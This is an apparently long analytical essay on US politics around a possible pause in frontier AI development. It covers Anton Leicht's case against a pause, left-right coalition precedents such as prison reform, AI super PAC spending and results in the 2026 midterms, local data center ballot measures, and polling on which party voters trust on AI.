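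AI is no longer obscure. Super PACs focused on it spent $72.3 million on the midterms (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, although *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more people named other factors, such as corruption and the cost of living. The poll conflicts less with David Shor's ranking of AI as 22nd than it seems to, because voters can call many things a major factor.

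Even a compromise among specialists can lead to attack ads. In 2026 Trahan and Obernolte published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have imposed stronger federal rules on frontier AI in exchange for overriding many state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a prominent safety group, ran ads against Trahan over the override. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, is the best-known advocate of the low-publicity approach to AI. In *The Flood*, he says the draft was never going to pass, but he worries about how the next legislator considering an unusual compromise will interpret the episode.

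In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht would reserve the quiet approach for policies where a crude version does more harm than good, including frontier safety rules and treaties. He concedes that large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs to AI could never pass quietly. He also admits that the approach delays the public's say, and says this objection worries him greatly. He answers that elected officials may try to solve a problem during their term and let voters judge the result. That answer is reasonable for incident reporting, but much less so for stopping a major industry, since a law the public never debated would have few defenders once the costs appeared.

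Congress could quietly pass the measures a pause would need, such as money for government testing, access for inspectors and an emergency power to halt a dangerous project. Private warnings have already led the executive branch to act. In ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, Leicht describes how banks that feared the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model contacted the Treasury, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then became closely involved in AI policy. The administration had promised to leave AI alone but soon intervened, though it mostly restricted who could use the model. A president who opposes a pause could also leave an emergency power unused.

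### Leicht's case against a pause

Leicht also thinks that people who care about AI safety should oppose a pause, even if they care only about preventing catastrophe. He wrote *Press Play To Continue* after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop data center construction.

His political argument is that support for a pause will not last, because the supporters want different things. Some worry about jobs, others about the environment or the power of technology companies. Such an alliance is good at blocking legislation, and it helped defeat the proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. To pass a law, its members would have to agree on what to stop. A voter who fears for her job might be content with a ban on selling AI agents, even if companies kept training stronger models for their own use, but someone who fears losing control of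 AI would see that training as the most dangerous part.

Leicht expects the safety advocates to lose these arguments because the other groups are bigger. Politicians would also want a victory before the presidential primaries, so they would pass a domestic halt and leave the treaty for later. Chips, money and researchers would then move to other countries, and development would resume where American voters had no influence over it. He therefore considers a half-successful pause worse than none. He would start with transparency rules and whistleblower protections, then build up independent audits, and regulate further only where the audits find problems.

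Leicht sees no moderates who stand to benefit from a radical demand, although campaigners often reply that such demands make moderate ones look reasonable. Democratic senators such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the Sanders bill within hours, and he suspects that condemning a pause will become an easy way for politicians to show that they are not against technology. An earlier essay, *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, adds that organized campaigning can discredit support that already exists. Leicht thinks senators rejected the 2025 moratorium because they believed the public anger was spontaneous, and that they might have dismissed that anger if they had traced it to safety funders.

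*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* is the best reply from the other side. It argues that Leicht assumes the political climate will stay roughly the same, while pause campaigners are betting that fear of AI will spread, including among legislators. It predicts that national security officials would fight a halt that bound only the United States, so the president would either veto it or negotiate an international one. It also argues that a movement against AI exists whether or not Leicht approves, and that safety advocates can only steer it by joining. Leicht has no clear answer to the reply's question of what he would do if his audits showed that a system was too dangerous to build, and this is the weakest point in his plan.

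Leicht answered that the prediction holds only if security officials are powerful enough to delay a popular pause for months or years but don't want to block it entirely. The reply was that a pause is too big a demand to pass by accident, so a Congress willing to enact one would understand the danger and write the law properly.

That seems right about a ban on training, which has little appeal to people who aren't worried about where AI is heading, but it is less convincing for data centers. The industry lost 40 of the 41 local ballot measures on data centers that Gage counts in November 2026, and probably few of those voters were thinking about extinction. The crude version of a pause that Leicht fears is already winning local votes. But national politics has moved further than he expected. Since he wrote, the heads of the leading labs have asked for pacing AI development, and a Republican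 has sponsored a draft bill that would allow limits on the growth of AI capabilities.

### Whether AI will polarize anyway

If every prominent issue in American politics becomes partisan, campaigners only lose allies by staying out of party conflict. Some people in AI safety expect AI risk to become partisan by 2028 whatever they do, because the country has two parties and primary voters punish compromise. Trump may have already started the process. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, described him as "all gas, no brakes" on AI and called agreement on federal regulation almost unimaginable that year.

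Data centers are the best counterexample. They became one of the most prominent local issues of 2026, and Weigel (2026) reported in *The year tech started losing* that the backlash had turned both Democrats and Republicans into AI skeptics. An issue can evidently become prominent without dividing the parties, at least for a year or two. It may help that data centers are local and that people can oppose one without taking a position on China.

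*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports experiments in several countries that tested competing political messages about the economic effects of AI and automation. The messages moved people's policy preferences in the expected directions, but made them less willing to take political action and less likely to support the most extreme petitions. As a result, polarization fell. If messages about catastrophic risk work similarly, publicity is less dangerous than Leicht fears, but also less useful to a movement with an extreme demand.

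A newer argument is that party backing does not harm a popular cause. garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, notes that when Sanders came out against Flock's license plate cameras, many right-wing users agreed with him while insulting him. Trump also retreated on tariffs under heavy partisan criticism, because the policy was unpopular. But he suspended many of his tariffs in April 2025 after stock and bond markets fell sharply. A pause would probably make stocks fall too, so the same pressure would push him to abandon it. garrison acknowledges that it would be exceedingly difficult to get Trump to do something he thinks is bad for the stock market.

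Restraint also loses campaigners fewer allies than the objection implies. The rules in the "Second Cause" essay allow them to work with Sanders as long as they also work with Hawley, and garrison wants to fund right-wing groups too. Campaigners do give up some frankness and the ability to promise one party their votes and money. *Politics is an EA blindspot* argues that norms against partisan talk have left the effective altruism community, a philanthropic movement closely tied to AI safety, with a poor understanding of the US government, which is probably the most consequential actor for any of its causes.

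Campaigners can't keep Trump quiet, but they can avoid giving other Republicans a reason to follow him. Maloy has already put her name to a bill that goes well beyond what he wants. Campaigners have little time to find more Republicans like her. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht expected the best chance for legislation to start right after the midterms and end when the presidential primaries begin in early 2028. If no Republican senator has backed limits on AI development by then, campaigners will have much less reason to keep refusing to ally with a party that wants them.

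## The case for a coalition of left and right

A pause campaign could also seek Republican votes openly, through a transpartisan coalition in which the left kept attacking billionaires and the right kept defending families and states' rights. In *Philanthropy in a Time of Polarization* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2014), Steven Teles, Heather Hurlburt and Mark Schmitt distinguished such coalitions from the compromises Congress used to make.

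In a compromise, experts offer a proposal that belongs to no ideology, and politicians near the center bargain until each side has given something up. This often worked between the 1960s and the 1990s, when Congress had many conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans. It works less well now that politicians worry about activists and media figures on their own side calling them disloyal. In 2007 nine Republicans signed on to a bill much like the Affordable Care Act, but no Republican voted for the act in 2010.

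According to *Can Transpartisan Coalitions Overcome Polarization?* (Hurlburt and Polimedio, 2016), a transpartisan proposal starts at the edges of the parties, and centrists are often the last to accept it. Backers on the left and right each present it as their own side's policy, so neither group has to defend a partial victory. Trahan and Obernolte's draft, the Great American AI Act, was instead a traditional compromise. A transpartisan bill would have to appeal to both Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon as written.

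### How conservatives turned against mass incarceration

Criminal justice reform is the best-documented success of a left-right coalition. In the 1980s and 1990s, Republicans and then Democrats competed to be harshest on crime, and the US came to hold 2.3 million prisoners. By 2015, several Republican presidential candidates wanted to lock up fewer people. In *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration*, Dagan and Teles (2015) give much of the credit to a small group of conservatives who began working for reform when it seemed hopeless.

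Liberals tended to blame mass incarceration on racism and crony capitalism. Conservatives came to see prisons as another wasteful government program, and evangelicals among them believed that offenders could find redemption. Neither side had to accept the other's explanation. Reason's review of Dagan and Teles's 2016 book *Prison Break* notes that the conservative reformers spoke an "indigenous" language and did not repeat progressive arguments.

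They also had messengers whom other conservatives trusted. Charles Colson, an aide to President Nixon, became a born-again Christian during the Watergate scandal, then spent seven months in prison and founded a prison ministry in 1976. He was strictly conservative on abortion and gay rights, so others on the right could not dismiss him as a liberal. Pat Nolan, a former Republican leader in California's legislature who had also served time, joined him and recruited old friends one by one. Grover Norquist, the anti-tax activist, had urged conservatives in 1993 to campaign on crime now that the Cold War was over. He later changed his mind, partly because the new ideas came from people he respected.

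Washington Monthly's *How Do You Get Ideologues to Change Their Minds?* (2016) calls this process *identity vouching*, Yale professor Dan Kahan's term for a respected member of a political group certifying that a new position is compatible with belonging to it.

The reformers' breakthrough came in Texas, which expected 14,000 more inmates within five years. Jerry Madden, a conservative Republican, was under orders from his party's House speaker not to build prisons. In 2007 he and John Whitmire, a Democratic state senator, changed the probation rules and got about $240 million for programs such as addiction treatment. Madden had asked activists from left and right to improve the probation plan together. He then promoted the Texas law in other states, where few people could accuse Texas of being soft on crime.

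Centrist and liberal foundations quietly paid for much of this work. Seema Gajwani, who ran the criminal justice program at one of the liberal foundations, said of her conservative grantees, "They use different words, which is what we want them to do." The Pew Charitable Trusts, another funder, credited these efforts with sentencing reforms in 31 states.

Congress took longer to act. Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, kept a sentencing bill off the floor in 2016. *The Prisoner Dilemma* (Harris, 2017) reports that Senator John Cornyn, who supported the bill, explained that it would have split Republicans just before an election. Trump then won the presidency on a promise of law and order, and The Marshall Project's *Can This Marriage Be Saved?* (2017) described an alliance under strain. The alliance survived, and in December 2018 Trump signed the First Step Act, which had passed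 the Senate 87–12 and shortened some federal sentences.

Pause campaigners can take some encouragement from that, since Trump had seemed unlikely to sign such a law. But his son-in-law Jared Kushner, whose father had been to prison, pressed him to do it, and no powerful group in his party stood to lose much. Dagan and Teles regard the absence of such a group as critical. Police and prosecutors opposed many of the reforms but could not block them inside the Republican party. Crime had also been falling since the early 1990s, so voters rewarded harshness less than they once had.

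Campaigners for a pause face an industry with money and access to the president, and public interest in AI is rising. An evangelical campaign for climate action may be the closer precedent. Between 2005 and 2009, environmental funders quietly supported evangelicals who cared about the climate, then pushed them to issue public statements that might sway conservative senators. The funders had underestimated how much fossil fuel producers mattered to the Republican coalition. Conservative leaders asked evangelical organizations to silence their pro-climate colleagues, and the organizations could do so without a backlash because the activists had not yet won over ordinary churchgoers. AI investors could likewise ask organizations to silence any pastor or populist who endorsed a pause.

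Dagan and Teles doubted that anyone could repeat the success of prison reform on issues that involve more regulation, taxes or spending. They thought one-party coalitions were "the only way forward" on those issues, and recommended transpartisan work for causes that restrain the state, such as limits on surveillance. A pause would involve more regulation, because the state would forbid some AI development and send inspectors to check.

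Bans may have better prospects than pessimists thought. In 2024 the House voted 352–65 for a bill to force the sale of TikTok or ban it, with large majorities of both parties in favor. But fear of China drove that vote, and the same fear is the usual Republican argument against a pause. Trump also declined to enforce the TikTok law for about a year.

### Where left and right have agreed on AI

The broadest agreement between left and right so far is the Senate's 99–1 vote on July 1, 2025, against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate's version of the ban would have used federal broadband money to pressure states into complying. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. She negotiated a milder version with Ted Cruz of Texas, then abandoned that deal and worked with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, to remove the ban. Only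 Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

The two sides gave different reasons for their opposition. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, quotes Democratic senator Chris Murphy, who said people wanted protection from abuse and accused the industry of controlling the White House. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, defended states' right to make their own laws. Others on the right worried about lonely young men and the decline of reading, while Democrats compared chatbots that harm children to the tobacco industry.

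The vote count exaggerates how many senators cared. Cruz had championed the ban but voted to remove it once the deal collapsed, and others may have voted for removal because it was clearly going to pass. By November 2025, Republicans were trying to revive the ban, and in December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The coalition that had removed the ban from a bill had no comparable way to stop an executive order.

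The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence comes closer to what pause campaigners want. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, organized the statement, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks) until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely and "strong public buy-in". Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it, as did Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

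Companies could comply with this prohibition and still build systems more capable than today's, as long as they stopped short of superintelligence. The statement also doesn't specify who would decide what counts as superintelligence or how anyone would enforce the prohibition. A short text without those details was probably the only kind that Bannon and Rice could both sign.

By signing, Bannon may assure some Trump voters that the cause fits their political identity. But conservatives who warn about AI have to contradict a Republican president who is denouncing their cause as a hoax, which Colson never had to do, and they can lose their standing quickly. Greene fell out with Trump over several issues and left Congress in January 2026.

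Local votes on data centers avoid this difficulty, because residents can oppose a building without taking a position on the president. Voters in 10 states decided 41 measures on November 3, 2026, and the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, as Gage notes. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counts 21 of the measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Conneaut and Defiance banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Piqua and Upper Sandusky banned them outright. According to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, put conditions on large operators seeking tax breaks.

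Granville is a college town, and Upper Sandusky is in a rural county that Trump carried easily in 2024. Journalists writing for different audiences also explained the results differently. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026), written for Fox Business, emphasized electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), written for the Black-led news outlet Capital B, emphasized utility bills, pollution and a fight that Black environmental organizers had led for years. A transpartisan coalition should look like this, with each side reaching the same vote through its own beliefs.

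Still, 40 out of 41 is not representative of national opinion, because such measures mostly reach the ballot where opponents are already organized. An October poll by Bowling Green State University is better evidence of opinion in Ohio, where 71% favored a temporary ban on new data center construction. A town also gives up little by refusing a data center, because the developer can build elsewhere and residents can keep using AI. A national halt to training would impose losses that people could not avoid in this way.

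### The super PACs of 2026

The midterms were a rough test of whether money does more good when a campaign spreads it across both parties. Estimates of AI super PAC spending range from Gage's $72.3 million to $79 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites the higher figure, which is another tracker's total across 68 House and Senate seats.

Leading the Future, the industry's main network, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stricter rules. Both networks supported Democrats and Republicans. Guardrails Alliance, with money from AI industry employees and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together,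 led by Democratic operatives, tried to make AI money a political liability and to make Democrats the party that confronts it. Gage attributes $27.9 million of the spending to the industry's side and $44.4 million to the groups that favor regulation.

| Network | Approach | Main general-election results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Backed industry-friendly candidates in both parties | Lost with Darline Graham (South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana 1st) and Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina 1st), all Republicans. Won with Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat (Florida 25th), and in safe seats |
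| Public First | Backed supporters of AI safeguards in both parties | Won with Democrats Manny Rutinel (Colorado 8th), Brian Poindexter (Ohio 7th), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania 7th) and Scott Wiener (California 11th). Lost with Republicans Carlos De La Cruz (Texas 35th), Rhett Marques (Alabama 2nd), Scott Singer (Florida 25th) and Alex Mealer (Texas 9th). Won with Republican Pete Ricketts (Nebraska Senate) |
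| Tomorrow Together | Attacked Republicans | All six targets lost: Jon Husted (Ohio Senate), Roger Marshall (Kansas Senate), and Representatives Ciscomani, Barrett, Van Orden and Bresnahan |
| Guardrails Alliance | Attacked candidates in order to make AI money a liability | All five targets lost: Husted, Flint, Buckhout, Jay Feely (Arizona 1st) and Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat (California 34th) |

These results are weaker evidence for tying the issue to one party than they first appear. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans that night, and most Republicans in close races would have lost whatever anyone spent on AI. The record of 11 out of 11 also counts Husted twice, so it covers only nine Republicans and Gomez. Suppose each of those nine Republicans had an 85% chance of losing without the ads. All nine would then lose about 23% of the time if the races were independent, and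 more often in practice, because a national swing moves such races together.

Florida's 25th district shows how much party mattered. Leading the Future supported the Democrat there and Public First supported the Republican. A voter who wanted stricter AI rules and judged the candidates by their backers would therefore have chosen the Republican, but the Democrat won. Public First's one successful Republican, Ricketts in Nebraska, may owe little to the group's support. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, spent almost $13.5 million against his independent opponent. Gomez's defeat is the only result on the list that a Democratic wave cannot explain, and one race is too little evidence to base a strategy on.

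There is no good comparison group either. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found Democrats running ads about the technology industry in 136 federal and gubernatorial races, at an estimated cost of $60 million. It counted only two such ads from Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against big technology companies and wrote before the votes were in, so its conclusion that the message worked deserves caution. But if so many Democrats were already running such ads, it is hard to tell what a super PAC's ads added.

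The industry's losses have the same problem. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Graham, whom her opponent, Annie Andrews, called "Data Center Darline", and one of them spent about $590,000 on Flint. Both candidates were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. The network mostly avoided such contests. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Overall win rates are therefore of little use, as White shows with Fairshake, which won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

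The candidates in the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district shared a party, so party affiliation can't explain the result. The race was also the most expensive fight over AI, taking $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the two big networks spent on primaries, by Sledge's count. Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, had about $15 million of support from Public First, while Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. The industry defeated Bores, the candidate it most wanted to punish, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

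None of these networks made a pause its central demand, so even a clear result would mostly be evidence about regulation. The transpartisan strategy also needs Republicans in Congress who are willing to vote for limits, which win rates do not measure. Public First lost four potential allies in the House and kept one in the Senate, Ricketts. He has co-written a bill to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but senators can support that to keep the US ahead, while a pause would require giving up some of that lead.

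### Blocking and building

Hurlburt and Polimedio studied four transpartisan campaigns and concluded that such coalitions had "more power to disrupt than to construct alternative policies". Their clearest example is the Common Core, a set of school standards that experts and governors of both parties had developed. Conservative media figures attacked it first, then left-wing activists joined in, and seven state legislatures overturned or suspended it. But the opponents had no shared alternative. Forty-two states were still using the standards in 2016, and several states that had dropped them had adopted very similar ones under another name.

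A campaign to cut the Pentagon's budget did better for a while. Progressives and Tea Party Republicans helped keep defense spending under legal caps, and it fell for four years. After the rise of the Islamic State and Russia's 2014 invasion of Ukraine, leaders of both parties restored much of the money.

Even the prison reformers had trouble creating new social programs. The liberal foundation that first developed "justice reinvestment" wanted to move money from prisons to schools, clinics and parks in the neighborhoods that sent the most people there. Conservatives would support cheaper punishment but not new social programs, and most of the savings that states reinvested went to probation, halfway houses and similar services. A group that included leaders of the American Civil Liberties Union later criticized how states used the savings and how little the reforms had cut incarceration.

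Blocking things ought to suit a coalition of left and right, but a pause requires a statute, because AI training continues if Congress does nothing. By contrast, a town can stop a data center by refusing permission, and senators could protect state AI laws by removing one provision from a bill. To pass a statute, pause campaigners have to agree on details that people can avoid when they share a slogan or veto a local project.

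The choice of regulator could divide the coalition early. A regulator would have to inspect companies and decide which training runs to forbid, and many conservatives who distrust AI companies also distrust federal agencies. Greene's defense of states' rights helped defeat a federal ban on state laws, but the same principle gives little support to federal licensing. A treaty would be even harder to agree on, because Bannon's wing of the party distrusts international bodies, while most left-wing supporters would presumably see an agreement with China as the main point of a pause.

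The coalition might argue most over exemptions. Defense hawks would want one for the military, but many on the left would consider military use the most dangerous. Patients' groups would welcome an exemption for medical research, but a model trained to design drugs may have other abilities that a pause is supposed to prevent. Allowing no exemptions would lose the coalition supporters who want only particular harms stopped, while allowing many would probably let companies continue most of their work.

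A partial solution is to change the default so that training requires a license. A later law could do this by extending the licenses in Schiff's MONITOR Act from release to training. A coalition that agreed on nothing else could then unite to oppose a particular license. It would have to win one difficult vote to create the system, but after that it would only need to block licenses. An administration that favored AI could still grant every application, and companies would sue over refusals.

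In their Stanford Social Innovation Review article, Teles, Hurlburt and Schmitt called opportunities for such coalitions "rare and getting rarer" and advised funders to put most of their resources behind one side and reserve some for work across parties. Pause campaigners could follow that advice by helping Democrats write a bill while funding conservative groups that already oppose unrestrained AI for their own reasons. Republicans would then have to vouch for a bill that began with the other party, a situation Colson and Nolan had worked for decades to avoid.

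## Which US party would claim AI risk

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to claim AI risk as an issue, partly because they can attack President Trump's record on AI without deciding what they would do instead. Opposition parties campaign against what the president favors, and Trump favors the AI industry. According to UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), 57% of Americans thought in September that he had handled AI poorly, up 7 points from March, and only 23% thought he had handled it well. But some Republicans object to AI more deeply than most Democrats do, and Trump will not be on the ballot in 2028.

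### The Democrats' head start

Democrats who may run for president in 2028 have been talking about technology much more. Mills and Curi reported on research by the group Upswing into 21 of them, including Gavin Newsom, Kamala Harris, Pete Buttigieg, Jon Ossoff and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Upswing collected nearly 30,000 X posts from 38 accounts and 3,868 press releases from the 16 who held office, all published between January 1 and October 15, 2026. Mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in the press releases, where only jobs and the economy came up more often.

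These figures are weak evidence about AI risk, because Upswing counted all mentions of technology, and the politicians' favorite subjects were data centers and phone bans in schools. Upswing also left out Republicans, so some of the growth may have come from everyone in politics talking more about AI that year. Upswing did the work for Reset Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for technology regulation. Rishi Bharwani, who directs Reset Tech's US work and has an interest in encouraging Democrats, said they were "taking a meaningful advantage" on a topic that had looked open to either party.

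House candidates were more hesitant, at least until Democratic groups began buying ads about AI in October. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) points out that the two richest AI networks, Leading the Future and Public First, mostly left AI out of their own ads. Their strategists presumably thought other subjects would move more votes. But House Democrats had a panel choosing AI policies to take up if they won the majority, and they drafted a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the market crashed.

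Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, has come closest to the campaigners' view. He has warned that people could lose control of AI as well as lose their jobs to it. The moratorium he and Ocasio-Cortez proposed would stop new data centers until Congress had passed laws on AI's safety and its effects on workers and the environment. It resembles a pause because it would be lifted once conditions were met, but existing data centers could keep running. Sanders is 85, so Ocasio-Cortez may have more influence on whether the party adopts the idea.

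Abdul El-Sayed, who will join the Senate from Michigan in January, wants to ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. His Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, had said AI development must slow down, so both major candidates in a swing state wanted some restraint. Guillen (2026), in *El-Sayed becomes first Muslim U.S. senator*, called the result a major victory for progressives. His win is poor evidence that voters wanted the ban, since Democrats won almost everywhere that night. El-Sayed called AI the most important issue of the election, but he tied it to jobs and affordability.

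### Democrats who want the industry's investment

Other prominent Democrats have spent years attracting AI companies. As governor of California, Newsom vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024, signed a milder one in 2025, and often boasts about how many leading AI companies the state has. In 2025, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania celebrated Amazon's promise to spend at least $20 billion on data centers there.

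In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a related split between Democrats who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation. A leading House Democrat had just undercut a bipartisan draft. Winning the majority has probably made this split more important, because Democrats now have to choose a particular bill to bring to the floor and can no longer leave their disagreements unsettled as they could in opposition.

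Upswing counts both Newsom and Ocasio-Cortez in its totals, although the two would probably govern very differently. A Newsom nomination might lead Democrats to favor audits and disclosure rules developed in partnership with AI companies. Ocasio-Cortez would be more likely to make the moratorium the party's position. So even if Democrats clearly claimed the issue, they might not want to slow AI development, let alone stop it.

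### What Republican critics could build on

Steve Bannon has used his show *War Room* for years to attack transhumanism, the movement to enhance humans through technology. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025 that transhumanism was incompatible with American ideals. That month he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to a federal testing program. The two later proposed banning AI companions for minors.

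Florida Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an "AI bill of rights" in December 2025 that included parental controls on chatbots and more local power over data centers. He also insisted that Trump could not override state laws by executive order. Mills and Curi call him one of the loudest Republican voices for state regulation. But he leaves office in January 2027, and his proposals would do little to slow the training of frontier models.

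Religious conservatives raise objections that Democrats seldom use. Many worry about what chatbots do to children and marriages, and some think companies trying to build a superhuman mind are playing God. In May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two evangelical leaders with ties to Trump, wrote him a letter supporting AI tools that cure diseases but opposing autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. Campaigners for a pause would agree with nearly all of that, but few of them could explain it to evangelicals as well as these leaders can.

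Data centers also give Republican politicians a reason to listen to these critics. The UMass Poll found that Republicans opposed a data center in their own community by 52% to 18%. Even Trump's strongest supporters, the most favorable group, opposed one by 42% to 25%. In September, the conservative Washington Examiner's *Blaming China won't save the Republican Party from an anti-AI voter revolt* (2026) warned the party that supermajorities on both sides disliked data centers.

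Republicans in Congress have more room to disagree with Trump on AI than his posts suggest. On September 14, the day Trump called the danger a hoax, Senate Republican leader John Thune said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). Nothing in his remark suggests he had in mind a bill that would slow development, but Senate leaders rarely contradict a president of their own party on the same day.

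The midterms weakened this group, as Rogers and Susan Collins both lost. Republicans from safe seats, such as Hawley, mainly worry about primaries, where Trump's endorsement still matters a lot. Republican voters have also become friendlier to the industry relative to Democrats. In 2024 OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by May 2026 the gap was 12 points, according to Axios (2026).

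### The party after Trump

The Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so Republicans will need a new presidential nominee in 2028. Vice President JD Vance is an obvious contender, and he sounds less comfortable with AI than Trump does. *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he told a Christian podcaster that a burial ceremony for a retired AI model made him very uncomfortable. He also called using AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". Earlier that year, he told Air Force Academy graduates that people, not machines, must make decisions over life and death.

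Two weeks after the podcast appeared, Vance rejected the lab leaders' calls to slow down. He said Americans should not be scared and called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse", according to *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026). *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026) describes Vance's position as a "half-skeptical act" that other Republicans could copy as they move beyond Trump.

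The two halves of that position are compatible because Vance's religious objections are to particular uses of AI and to people treating it as a person. He could turn those objections into rules for chatbots and still let companies train stronger models as fast as they liked. He also has long-standing connections in Silicon Valley and would have to defend the administration's record in a campaign. For now, his softer tone suggests that he expects Republican voters to have doubts about AI, but it is little evidence that he would slow its development.

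Still, a politician who has already described AI companies as spiritually dark would find it easier than Trump to support limits after an accident. And if Hawley or DeSantis ran and attacked Vance as the AI industry's candidate, Republican primary voters would hear both positions from politicians they regard as their own, and the party would have to choose between them.

### What the trust polls measured

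Polls differ on which party Americans trust more on AI, and they differ even more in how many people named either party. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a near tie in an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults.

| Poll | Date (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Named neither party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, in Rothschild | Published September 15 | 40% | 42% | 18% |
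| AP-NORC, in Labow | September 24–28 | 23% | 21% | 56% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 29 | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| Navigator Research | October 1–5 | 32% | 23% | 44% |

Question wording explains most of the differences in the last column. AP-NORC let people answer that neither party could be trusted to do a good job, and 39% did. Quinnipiac asked which party would do a better job and recorded "no difference" only if the respondent volunteered it. 13% did, and another 16% gave no opinion. The Times/Siena poll probably also pushed people to choose, since 82% named a party.

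Many people with no view on AI policy probably answer such a question by naming the party they like better in general. Quinnipiac's results fit that explanation. Democrats led by 13 points on AI, and by 12 points when the same voters said which party they wanted to control the House. On health care, an issue on which voters have trusted Democrats more for decades, their lead was 24 points. Most of their advantage on AI may therefore have come from being the more popular party that autumn.

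The Times/Siena poll was worse for Democrats. They trailed on AI but led on every other issue in the poll, including traditionally Republican ones such as immigration (by 7 points) and the deficit (by 10).

If both Quinnipiac and the Times/Siena poll pushed voters to choose, wording can't explain why their results differ so much, but the dates may help. The Times published its poll the morning after Trump's "hoax" post, so nearly all the interviews must have come before the post, and several polls taken after it favored Democrats. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, based on a survey of likely voters from September 16 to 20, gave them a "significant advantage", even though Rasmussen's polls tend to favor Republicans. Mills and Curi report that likely voters also trusted Democrats more in the September Economist/YouGov poll. In that survey, 53% of Democrats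 but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

But AP-NORC also interviewed people after Trump's post, and found Democrats ahead by only 2 points. Perhaps the post mainly affected people with weak opinions, who chose Democrats when they had to pick a party and "neither" when that was an option. Differences between samples may also matter. In the Times/Siena poll, Republicans led on AI by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30, so a pollster who reached slightly more young voters, or gave them slightly more weight, would find a different party ahead.

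Navigator asked about trust in "Trump and Republicans", and only 33% approved of Trump's handling of AI. His name may have pushed some people away from the Republican answer or attracted loyal supporters to it. A Republican nominee with a better reputation on AI might do better than this poll implies.

Distrust of both parties is the most consistent result. In February and March 2026, voters told NBC News that they trusted neither party on AI (The Washington Times, 2026). In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. All these polls came before the midterms. If Democrats now hold hearings and pass bills on AI, more people will have a record to judge them by, and the "neither" answers should fall. If they stay high through 2027, the party's extra press releases will have had little effect.

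### What a party would be claiming

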